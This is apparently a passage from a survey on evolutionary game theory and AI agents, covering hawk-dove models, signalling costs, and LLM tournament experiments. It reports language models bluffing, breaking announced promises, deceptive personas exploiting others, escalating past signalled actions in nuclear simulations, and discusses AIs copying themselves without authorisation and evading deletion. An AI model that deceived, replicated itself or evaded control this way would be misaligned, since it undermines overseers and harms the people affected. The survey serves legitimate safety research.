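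In the running example, suppose that a bluffer takes the whole 6 from a weak rival but always loses to a strong one, for a payoff of −10. An honest weak agent gets 3 and 0 from the same encounters. Sending a false message carries no penalty in itself, but because the bluffer may meet a strong rival, bluffing has a higher expected payoff than honesty only if strong agents make up less than 3/13 of the population, or about 23%.

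Bluffing can persist even when it is dangerous. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* modelled a society with three ranks, loosely based on paper wasps, in which middle-ranking agents could pose as top-ranking ones. Only extremely strict punishment eliminated deception. Under moderate punishment, bluffing persisted as long as it stayed fairly rare. Mantis shrimps, fiddler crabs and American goldfinches all bluff in aggressive encounters, according to *When honesty and cheating pay off*.

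### Contests of persistence

In a "war of attrition", which Maynard Smith analysed in 1974, two agents claim the same resource and wait, without fighting or sending messages, until one leaves and the other takes it. Suppose the resource is worth V and each agent loses 1 per unit of time spent waiting. If one agent leaves first, at time t, it gets −t and its rival gets V − t.

No fixed waiting time is stable, because a newcomer that waited slightly longer would win every contest against the residents. A stable strategy must therefore be random, and every waiting time it uses must earn the same. Staying for a further short interval dt costs dt, and it wins V if the rival leaves during that interval. The two balance if a rival that is still present leaves with probability dt/V. A constant rate of leaving, 1/V, produces the distribution

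p(t) = (1/V) exp(−t/V).

The expected gain is zero, because leaving at once gains nothing and every other waiting time must have the same expected gain. With V = 6, each contestant is prepared to wait 6 units on average, and the first one leaves after 3 on average. Each side therefore loses an average of 3 per contest by waiting and wins a prize of 6 half the time, so together they lose as much on average as the prize is worth. In about 14% of contests the wait exceeds 6 units, so even the winner loses more than it gains.

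Reducing the loss from each unit of waiting doesn't reduce the total loss. If contestants for a prize worth V each lose k per unit of time, each leaves at a rate of k/V. Software agents that lose a tenth as much per unit of time will therefore wait ten times as long on average and lose just as much overall. A convention about which contestant stays could prevent this loss, since a contestant that expects its rival to stay does best to leave immediately.

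Because the rate is constant, knowing how long an agent has already waited also doesn't help its rival predict how much longer the agent will stay. Any visible sign that the agent was about to leave would encourage the rival to hold on.

### What AI does to the cost of signalling

Language models let anyone write a fluent, well-targeted message with almost no effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the effect on Freelancer.com, where people apply for coding jobs with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models became common, tailoring a proposal more closely to the job by one standard deviation raised the applicant's chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer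 predicted successful completion.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written signals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are for a complete loss of the signal, and the senders were people rather than AI agents. But the mechanism is the same as in the example, where the weak agent's cost of signaling falls below the value of being believed.

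When senders can choose how much to signal, honest signals may survive AI assistance, but at a higher total cost. If each unit of signal costs a strong agent 1 and a weak agent 4, the strong agent needs to send only 0.75 units, at a total cost of 0.75, because matching that would cost the weak agent 3, the full value of an opponent's retreat. If AI assistance cuts the unit costs to 0.5 and 0.6, the strong agent must send 5 units, at a total cost of 2.5. Its total cost more than triples because the two agents' unit costs have moved closer together. If both had fallen in the same proportion, the total would still be 0.75. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) finds the same effect in a model of firms that sell AI assistance: easier imitation can force able senders to produce so much more that their total cost rises despite the savings on each unit. In other cases, able and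 less able senders pool, meaning they send the same signal.

Vaccari's model also includes a "hard signal" for which AI is a poor substitute, such as a supervised work trial. For AI agents, the equivalent might be a new problem that the rival chooses and times. A weak agent can copy a strong one's messages or recorded demonstrations, but a new problem has no existing answer to copy. Such a test would show ability but not resolve. Agents might also be able to prove some facts about themselves directly.

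Burning computing power is a less certain signal. An agent that solves a useless puzzle requiring a lot of computing power shows that it had that much to use. This reveals strength if computing power decides the contest and an agent with plenty loses little by using some up. But if anyone can rent computing power at the same price, strong and weak agents pay the same to solve the puzzle, and solving it may reveal only how much the sender wants the prize or how rich its operator is.

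### Bluffs and promises between language models

Language models bluff often in experiments, but not in the proportions that equilibrium theory predicts. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) used a game in which two agents each drew a private number from 1 to 6 and claimed to hold that number or a higher one. The higher claim earned 3 points. A challenger gained 4 points by catching a bluff and lost 2 by challenging an honest claim. In the computed equilibrium, agents always overstate a 1 or a 2 and are otherwise honest. A third of the claims open to challenge are then bluffs, so challenging has an average payoff of zero.

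On numbers from 1 to 3, this equilibrium implies a bluffing rate of 67%. The models' rates ranged from 11% to 73%, and a fixed rate for each model predicted its choices at least as well as any equilibrium did. Two plainer descriptions of the same rules raised the rate of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near 59% with every wording. A bluffing rate measured with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave with another.

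Some models have the opposite weakness. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that in Liar's Poker, another bluffing game, a language model's bids tracked its hand so closely that they revealed it.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would keep to public announcements in six one-round games for three to five players. Each model was told what every player, itself included, had announced, and then chose its action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Most models did so without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the experiment doesn't show whether models keep promises they choose to make.

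Messages that are free to send can still change the outcome of a game. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let pairs of small open models exchange one sentence before each round of four repeated games, including Snowdrift, which ranks its payoffs in the same order as Chicken. Across all the games, agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them, and average payoffs rose. Much of this improvement came from two models that, without messages, had switched actions almost every round even when one action was always better. The messages may therefore have done more to make erratic players consistent than to inform rational ones. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested four larger models on similar games and found that messages often changed the results,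 but in no consistent direction across models.

A November 2026 study connects communication to evolutionary stability. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, had copies of Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, play a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A random error reversed 10% of actions, so a defection might be an accident. Prompts gave each agent a hidden persona. Neutral agents maximised their own payoff, benevolent agents refrained from deceiving or exploiting others, and deceptive agents misled them for gain. Every pairing played 15 games with free messages and 15 without. The average payoffs per round to the persona at the left were:

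| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Only the benevolent persona is evolutionarily stable here, because it earns 1.90 against itself and the other personas earn less than that against it. These figures fit the results of the games with messages, where the benevolent persona was stable in 70% of resamples and deceptive agents died out. Without messages, the neutral persona was stable in 86% of resamples and the deceptive persona in 26%.

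The result depends on a narrow margin, since benevolent agents can invade a neutral population because they earn 2.34 there against the residents' 2.33. The invasion also makes the population worse off, as benevolent agents average only 1.90 among themselves. They intended to cooperate in just 33% of rounds with messages, but they never broke a promise to do so, while deceptive agents broke 84% of such promises. All these agents were one fairly small model under different instructions, so the experiment doesn't show which dispositions would arise without those instructions.

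Lying failed in this game because the victim could defect in response. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested a four-player game in which agents either harvested a shared resource or cleaned it, which earned nothing but kept it productive. With messages, one deceptive agent earned 7.13 per round and the three benevolent agents earned 1.38 each. Without messages, the deceptive agent earned 3.76 and the others 2.14 each. The deceptive agent often promised to clean and then harvested, and the others couldn't punish it without ruining the resource for themselves. As in Enquist's model, free messages stay honest only if receivers can make liars worse off.

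Models' threats to each other have not always matched their actions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and simultaneously chose a real one, from options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At the middle levels, which included the first nuclear steps, in 70% of cases it escalated further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall.

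Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and other nuclear-level actions. A reputation for honesty didn't always help either. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled and practised restraint, so its rivals escalated safely and it lost every game against other models. It won 75% of games with a deadline. In one of these, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a conventional move on the final turn, citing its record of doing less than it threatened. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into all-out war.

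The sample is small, with only one game for each model against itself, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not isolate their effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that every simulation was in English. Threats may also have failed so often because some scenarios described retreat as the start of a collapse in alliances or the end of a regime. If yielding is as bad as losing a war, C in Grafen's sense is close to zero, and even a fully believed threat gives the other side no reason to back down.

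## What must hold for an evolutionary model to fit AI agents

Experiments like Payne's nuclear crises show how particular language models act when a researcher places them in a contest. The hawk-dove model instead predicts which strategies will remain after selection. Animals undergo selection whether or not anyone intends it. AI agents may not, so the step from "this strategy is evolutionarily stable" to "AI agents will tend to use it" needs several premises:

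1. Copies of an agent keep its strategy with little change.
2. Payoffs in the game determine how many copies each strategy leaves.
3. Agents meet at random, and not more often with their own kind.
4. The menu of strategies stays fixed.
5. The two sides of a contest choose independently.
6. An agent's action does not depend on inspecting its rival.

The selection the model describes occurs only if premises 1 and 2 hold. The calculation that gave 60% Hawks assumes premises 3 to 6, so if one of them fails, the stable share may be different.

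### Copying and redesign

Software seems to satisfy premise 1 better than any animal does, because every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers learned in training. But selection also requires variation. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) points out that a single large model has no natural source of heritable variation, and that even a group of models becomes more alike if they all train towards one objective. Most of the variation among AI agents comes from developers, who change models on purpose, and from customers, who give the same model different instructions.

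A few systems do copy themselves with variation. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes a minimal language model that writes out its own program, sometimes with changes that its descendants inherit. The experimenters had not yet seen selection improve the model, because the original copied itself so well that it left little room for improvement. So they built a deliberately poor copier and let it evolve.

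Deliberate redesign can also be much faster than selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares the two in a population whose members choose between two actions. Each generation, the environment determines which action succeeds, and only the members that chose it reproduce. The population grows fastest when the share of members choosing each action equals that action's chance of success.

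Suppose this chance rises from 50% to 70%, and one member in a million already has the right behaviour for the new conditions. By Lo and Zhao's formula, selection alone needs about 170 generations to bring that member's descendants to half the population. If the other members can instead learn, closing a fifth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the improvement, the population recovers 99% of its lost growth in 11 generations. It does so even if no member starts with the right behaviour, in which case selection alone would achieve nothing. Agents that also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best one adapt even faster.

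In Lo and Zhao's model, members do not fight each other, so the best behaviour stays the same while they adapt. In a contest, the best behaviour changes as agents adapt, so fast redesign may overshoot. If half of all agents are Hawks, a new agent does better as a Hawk. But if every developer makes that choice at once, all agents become Hawks and earn −2, which gives every developer a reason to switch to Dove. The replicator equation avoids such swings only because it assumes gradual change.

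New releases also violate premise 4. If developers add strategies faster than the population settles, the stable state for any one set of strategies is of little use for predicting what agents will be doing.

### What developers and customers select for

Premise 2 is the hardest to satisfy in a market. Developers choose which models to release based on test scores, running costs and complaints, and customers choose based on price and reliability. Success in contests with other agents is at most one of several considerations.

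Suppose customers in the running example dislike aggressive agents, and this reduces the number of copies a Hawk leaves by as much as a loss of k points would. The Hawk's advantage over the Dove falls from 3 − 5x to 3 − k − 5x, where x is the share of Hawks, and the stable share of Hawks falls from 0.6 to 0.6 − k/5. Hawks therefore drop from 60% to 40% of the population when k is 1, and disappear when k is 3.

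Customers can also make aggression more common. If they notice every prize their agents win but only half of the damage from lost fights, they choose as though C were 5. That is less than V, so the aggressive product always looks better, and Hawks take over. Everyone then earns −2, even though each customer picked the agent whose record looked better. Lo and Zhao prove a related result: when agents search for improvements using a wrong measure of success, their measured performance keeps improving while their behaviour converges on the wrong target, and more search only speeds this up. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly.

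An option can spread just because it is popular, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Jansson simulated guests choosing among five restaurants of equal quality. When guests favoured fuller restaurants more than proportionately, one restaurant came to dominate. The same could happen if customers pick an AI model because most others use it, so a model's large market share does not show that it handles conflict well.

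Imitation between agents comes closer to satisfying premise 2 if agents can see how well others are doing. But they usually see only what a rival does, not the rule behind it. Retaliators in a peaceful population have no occasion to fight back, so agents that imitate them may learn to share without learning to retaliate.

### When learning works like selection

Reinforcement learning offers a better fit, because here the replicator equation can describe a single agent. The probability that the agent plays Hawk takes the place of the share of Hawks in a population. In a simple rule called Cross learning, the agent tries an action and receives a reward u, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then moves its probability of repeating that action towards 1, by a fraction αu of the remaining distance, where α is the learning rate. If x is the probability of Hawk, and Hawk and Dove bring average rewards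 u(H) and u(D), the expected change in x is

αx(1 − x)u(H) − α(1 − x)x·u(D) = αx(1 − x)[u(H) − u(D)].

This is the replicator equation multiplied by α. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits the general theorem to Börgers and Sarin, who proved in 1997 that the learner's path approaches the replicator path as the learning rate goes to zero. Lucky and unlucky rounds average out when the steps are small.

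However, two agents that learn separately correspond to two populations, so one should learn to play Hawk and the other Dove. A single policy that plays both sides corresponds to one population and moves towards playing Hawk 60% of the time, provided each update treats the other side's behaviour as fixed. Updates that accounted for both sides changing together would maximise the average payoff, 3 − 5x², where x is the probability of playing Hawk, and the policy would learn to always play Dove.

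Large neural networks usually learn by policy gradient methods, which adjust a score for each action and then convert the scores into probabilities. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the adjustment as the action's probability times the amount by which its value exceeds the average. This looks like the replicator equation, but it changes the scores and not the probabilities. For Hawks and Doves, converting the scores gives

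rate of change of x = 2x²(1 − x)²(3 − 5x).

The agent still settles at 60%, but learning nearly stops when one action is rare. At x = 50%, it runs at half the speed of the replicator equation, and at x = 1%, at 2% of that speed. An agent that has almost stopped fighting will therefore be slow to resume when its rivals change. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), Hennes, Morrill and colleagues found that standard policy gradients could perform poorly even under mild changes in the environment. They changed one line of the algorithm to make it follow the replicator equation, and the new version adapted faster and did better in three card games.

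The match also depends on how accurately an agent estimates its rewards. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, takes the replicator form in continuous time if its estimates of each action's value are correct, according to *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021). *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) shows that, for a related family of learning rules, estimates are good enough if their bias and variance shrink fast enough.

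Differences in learning speed can change which strategy a population ends up playing. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), a population of learners plays a repeated game in which each can reward or punish the other's last move. In one example, learners with equal learning rates were bound to reach a state where they always defected. With unequal rates, they moved towards tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's previous move.

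An evolutionary model fits AI agents only while they are learning from the outcomes of the contest being modeled. Developers train language models mainly to predict text, satisfy human raters and complete tasks, and a model's weights usually stay fixed after release. A model trained this way has not gone through the process that the replicator equation describes.

### Copies that meet copies

Premise 3 fails when agents can choose partners or when a platform groups similar agents. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) notes that earlier proofs about learning and stable strategies did not cover partner selection, which changes the mix of opponents each agent faces.

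Suppose that with probability r an agent meets one of its own type for certain, and otherwise meets an agent at random. The stable share of Hawks is then

0.6 − r/(1 − r).

If r is 20%, Hawks fall to 35% of the population and the average payoff rises from 1.2 to 2.16. Once r reaches 37.5%, Hawks disappear. Hawks do worst when they meet each other, and Doves do better with other Doves than with Hawks, so a moderate tendency to meet one's own type can eliminate fighting.

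Premise 5 can fail even when agents meet at random. If 80% of agents run on the same model, 64% of random meetings are between two copies of it. Given the same prompt and no source of randomness, both copies do the same thing, so they either both yield and get 3 each or both fight and get −2 each. For one to fight while the other yields, they would need a convention based on something like different labels.

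How an agent should choose against its own copy is disputed. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, explain that evidential decision theory judges an action by the outcome to expect if the agent takes it. An agent can expect its copy to make the same choice, so yielding is worth 3 and fighting −2. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, and one copy's choice does not cause the other's, so the ordinary analysis still applies. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite evidence that one common type of learner behaves more like a causal agent, while some other learning methods produce evidential behaviour.

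Selection depends only on the payoffs agents receive, not on how that dispute is settled. If copies of a model mostly meet each other, models that yield will do better than models that fight, whatever reasoning they use.

An agent that could recognise each rival's strategy would break premise 6 and destabilise the mixture of 60% Hawks. It would fight Doves and yield to Hawks, earning an average of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, twice what everyone else gets. Such agents would spread until they often met each other, and the hawk-dove table doesn't include payoffs for those encounters. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that software agents might inspect one another by reading each other's code.

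### Multiplying the payoffs

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested how language models respond when every payoff in a game is multiplied by the same factor, which should make no difference. Making every payoff ten times as large leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. The replicator equation also predicts that the population will follow the same path to the same end point, only ten times faster.

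In a small population whose members imitate each other at random, the size of the payoffs does matter. In the model Han and colleagues used, an agent compares its payoff with another's and is more likely to copy the other the more that agent out-earned it. At their setting, an agent copies a rival that earned one point more with a probability of only about 52.5%. If all payoffs are a hundred times larger, copying becomes almost certain. Larger payoffs thus strengthen selection, which in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they studied favoured agents that always defect, until these almost took over.

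The researchers then had five commercial models each play ten-round games against itself, with all payoffs multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They used five languages and told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish, for a total of 10,000 games. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the payoff scales.

| Model | Lowest rate of cooperation | Highest rate of cooperation |
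|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% | 49% |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% |

Taken together, the models became more cooperative as the numbers grew, the opposite of the small-population prediction. At factors of 0.25 and above, 26% to 31% of the models' records most resembled constant defection, compared with 45% to 100% in the evolutionary calculation. All eighty tested versions of that calculation moved towards defection. But GPT and Grok accounted for most of the models' shift towards cooperation, and Qwen became slightly less cooperative.

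Han and colleagues caution that this does not test one account against the other. The evolutionary calculation describes selection among rules, whereas the models were fixed agents that never multiplied or died out. They suggest four possible causes for the models' behaviour, including how models represent small decimal numbers and the influence of prompt text that did not change with the payoffs, but their design can't distinguish between the four.

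The results bear more directly on premise 1. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini reversed this, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told to be selfish. Copying a model together with its instructions therefore doesn't guarantee the same behavior in a game with different numbers. All five models also based their choices more on their own previous move than on their partner's, so they are poor examples of strategies that depend on responding to the other side, such as Retaliator.

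### The argument from rivals in nature

Some arguments rely on examples from nature instead of models. Brennan-Marquez, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that powerful rivals with different goals usually settle into mutualism, avoidance or indifference. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves deter other predators, and the wolves catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. People and jellyfish mostly avoid each other, and people ignore plankton. Brennan-Marquez expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to follow the same pattern. Greater ability would make it easier for AGI to destroy humanity, but also easier to avoid people or cooperate with them, so Brennan-Marquez sees no reason to expect a different distribution of outcomes.

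The examples show that a large difference in power need not lead to extermination. But the argument also depends on treating AGI as another draw from the same distribution, and the natural record is a doubtful sample. Most pairs of species never compete for the same thing, while the relevant question for AGI is how rivals behave when both want the same resource, such as electricity or land. The living world also contains only pairs in which neither species has wiped out the other. Humans' ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction, and a count of present-day relationships omits those rivalries.

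Greater ability also changes the balance between fighting and avoidance. Against a determined opponent, a fight over the prize in the running example is worth −2 at even odds, but 4.4 to a side that wins 90% of the time. On the other hand, greater ability may open up other sources of the same resource, which would make this prize less valuable. Brennan-Marquez is right that ability alone does not settle which effect is larger, but that is no reason to think the balance stays the same.

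Humans also differ from jellyfish in being able to build a second AGI. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI would find it much easier to dismantle humanity than to monitor people closely enough to stop them from creating a competitor. That, too, is a guess about relative difficulty, but this motive for attack has no counterpart in most of the natural examples.

### Natural selection as a warning

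The same biology has also led to the opposite conclusion. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition between companies and between militaries would favour AI agents that replace people, deceive others and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" broadly, for any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI manager that lays off thousands of workers would count as selfish, even if it believed it was doing nothing wrong.

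Agents can be selfish in this sense without being ready to fight. Hawks remain a minority if injury does more than twice as much harm as the prize does good, however selfish the contestants are. The danger Hendrycks describes therefore depends partly on whether people can still make aggression harmful to the AI agent that attempts it.

*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, is the main philosophical reply. They accept that AI development meets a minimal definition of natural selection, but compare it to the breeding of domestic animals because developers decide which models to keep and can select for obedience and docility. In the terms used here, premise 2 fails in a way that favours people. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that the serious danger lies in AI that goes "feral" and reproduces without human control.

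The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels doubt that domestication offers much safety. They argue that breeders chose traits such as milk yield or coat colour, which had no effect on human control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could weaken that control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. His example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program acts only on the board, while companies now sell agents that send messages, spend money and run other software.

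The two sides also disagree about how much it matters that many people can copy and modify open models. Müller and co-authors see this as closer to ecology than to breeding. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also shaped dogs and crops, and that varied tastes make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one dangerous direction. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its visible behaviour, which may not reveal a rare but catastrophic failure.

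Even if people breed each agent successfully, the agents may still produce bad results together. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7. The quality of the whole service is the lower of the two numbers, and this is all people care about. Each agent's payoff is this quality plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower number, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The same incentive to undercut exists at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is the worst possible service, with both agents choosing 0, even though each agent's payoff never differs from the service's quality by more than 4.

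Experiments can now partly test whether agents could escape breeding by humans altogether. Müller and colleagues cite work in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and other work in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable tests of whether a deployed system, including the software around the model, can evolve.

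Escaped agents could copy themselves without anyone's approval. Their numbers would depend on how well they obtained computing time and avoided removal, so premise 2 would hold far better than it does in a market. Attempts to delete them would also select for those hardest to find, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Tierra, a program in which digital organisms compete for memory and processing time inside a closed system, has produced parasites and evolutionary arms races. Boudry expects a lasting contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and thinks catastrophe would require a rogue AI to improve itself too quickly for defenders to respond.

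## Evolutionary tournaments and conflict games with language models

Researchers can simulate selection among AI agents, whether or not the agents ever reproduce on their own. They let language models play a game, make more copies of the high scorers and repeat. Researchers use such experiments, and simpler ones that only record how models play, to study three questions: how a given model behaves, which model scores best against certain opponents, and which behaviour would spread if scores determined the number of copies. The answers can differ. For example, a lone Hawk among Doves wins every contest, but selection in that population stops increasing the share of Hawks at 60%.

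### Tournaments between fixed models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In six of them, one Google model and one OpenAI model competed with ten classic hand-written strategies, such as tit-for-tat and Grim Trigger, which defects for the rest of the match once its opponent defects. Each model and strategy was entered twice, making 24 players, and all the players played one another. The prompt told the models to maximise their score and gave them the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after each round. Across all seven tournaments, the models made 31,949 decisions and wrote a short rationale for each.

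The chance of ending matters because a player can retaliate only if there is another round. Against an opponent that answers one defection by defecting forever, steady cooperation earns 3 per round, while defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is the better choice only if the chance of ending is at most 50%. Payne and Alloui-Cros set that chance at 10%, 25% or 75%, so players can sustain cooperation in the first two cases but not in the third.

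Each tournament had five phases. Between phases, the program multiplied each strategy's number of copies by the square of its score relative to the average, rounded the result and restored the total to 24. One tournament also put a random player back into the population in every phase, as a crude form of mutation. The table shows the four tournaments with the newer pair of models, in which each model started with two copies.

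| Chance of ending after each round | Cooperation, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation, GPT-4o-mini | Final copies, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Final copies, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| **10%, with mutation** | 84% | 87% | 3 | 2 |
| **25%** | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| **75%** | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

When matches were likely to end immediately, Gemini almost stopped cooperating and took over most of the population, finishing with 16 copies. GPT-4o-mini cooperated more than ever and died out before the third phase. The only other survivor, with 8 copies, was a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. Once only these two remained, they defected against each other nearly all the time and earned about the same. Their final shares therefore mostly reflect how fast each had grown while there were still cooperators to exploit.

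With long matches, the language models survived but did not win. The most successful player in the 10% tournament, which grew to 7 copies, was a program that estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply. In the same tournament with two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, each model kept its two copies while Grim Trigger grew to 5.

In the 25% tournament with the newer models, no strategy gained or lost a copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros see this as a balancing point between cooperation and exploitation, but rounding may explain it. A strategy with two copies gains a third only if it scores about 12% above the average, and loses one only if it scores about 13% below. Smaller advantages would accumulate under the replicator equation, but here rounding erased them after every phase.

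Each tournament also ran only once. In the seventh, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini started with four copies each, alongside the estimating program and a random player. Claude and GPT-4o-mini both cooperated in about 96% of their moves, but Claude finished with 5 copies and GPT-4o-mini with 3. With only one run, we can't tell whether that difference was due to chance.

### Selection among strategies that models write

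Models can also write complete strategies in advance. Willis and colleagues developed this method for older models, and Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied it to four newer ones: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in ordinary language and then turned them into code. The programs played 1,000-round matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma with access to each other's moves but not each other's code.

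Selection followed a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in small populations. Each of twelve agents has one of the three attitudes and draws a random program with that attitude for every match. One agent at a time reproduces, with a probability that rises with its payoff, and its copy replaces another agent at random. This continues until all twelve have the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, which is the benchmark. The table shows how often aggression took over in 500 runs per condition, using the plainest of three prompts. In the columns with errors, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

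| Author of the programs | Equal start | Equal start, with errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark without selection** | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

Without errors, aggression did much worse than chance, even when it started with a two-thirds majority. Errors removed most of this disadvantage, probably because one accidental defection can start a long exchange of retaliation between two programs that would otherwise cooperate.

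Zúñiga Bolívar calls the result a cooperative bias, since cooperative programs were the most frequent winners in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. That count is fragile because cooperative and neutral programs treat each other almost identically, so which of them wins is nearly random. For Claude with the plain prompt, each won 49% of runs. The finding that aggressive programs seldom take over from an equal start when there are no errors is firmer.

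Even this does not show that the models prefer to cooperate. The same model wrote all three kinds of program, so the contest measures how its aggressive programs fare against its cooperative ones. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive programs did badly because they almost never cooperated and its cooperative programs retaliated. The aggressive programs averaged 1.06 per round, against 2.32 for the cooperative ones.

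When Claude criticised and rewrote its own strategies, takeovers by aggressive strategies from a majority start without errors rose from 12% to 59%. But the rewritten aggressive programs earned 2.43 per round against each other, up from 1.00 for the originals. They must have cooperated much of the time, so a population they take over is far from constant mutual defection.

In this study a good result could also reflect a model's skill at programming, because each model translated its own strategies into code. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, avoided this problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini translate the strategies of four Chinese models. With an equal start, no errors and the plain prompt, aggressive programs took over in 1% of runs for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 in between. The average was 5%, the same as for the four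 Western models, so a model's country of origin predicted very little.

Qwen3-Max wrote the most extreme aggressive programs, which never cooperated and earned 43% as much as its cooperative ones. Across the four laboratories, cooperative programs were the most frequent winners in only 6 of 12 combinations. With a second translator, this rose to 9, which confirms that the count depends heavily on near-ties.

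Selection may also work differently in larger groups. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Willis and colleagues later simulated hundreds of agents that imitate one another, and found that newer models led to worse outcomes for the group. It is not known whether the population size or the form of selection explains the difference.

### Chicken and the first strike

Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma because fighting is the worst reply to an opponent who fights. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including an ordinary and a high-stakes version of Chicken. The models made 826,990 decisions. Sixteen of them, mostly small, played one another and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials of each pairing. The nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial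 each. Affonso groups Chicken with a signalling game and a cheap-talk game, but the index of risk-taking counts only choices in Chicken.

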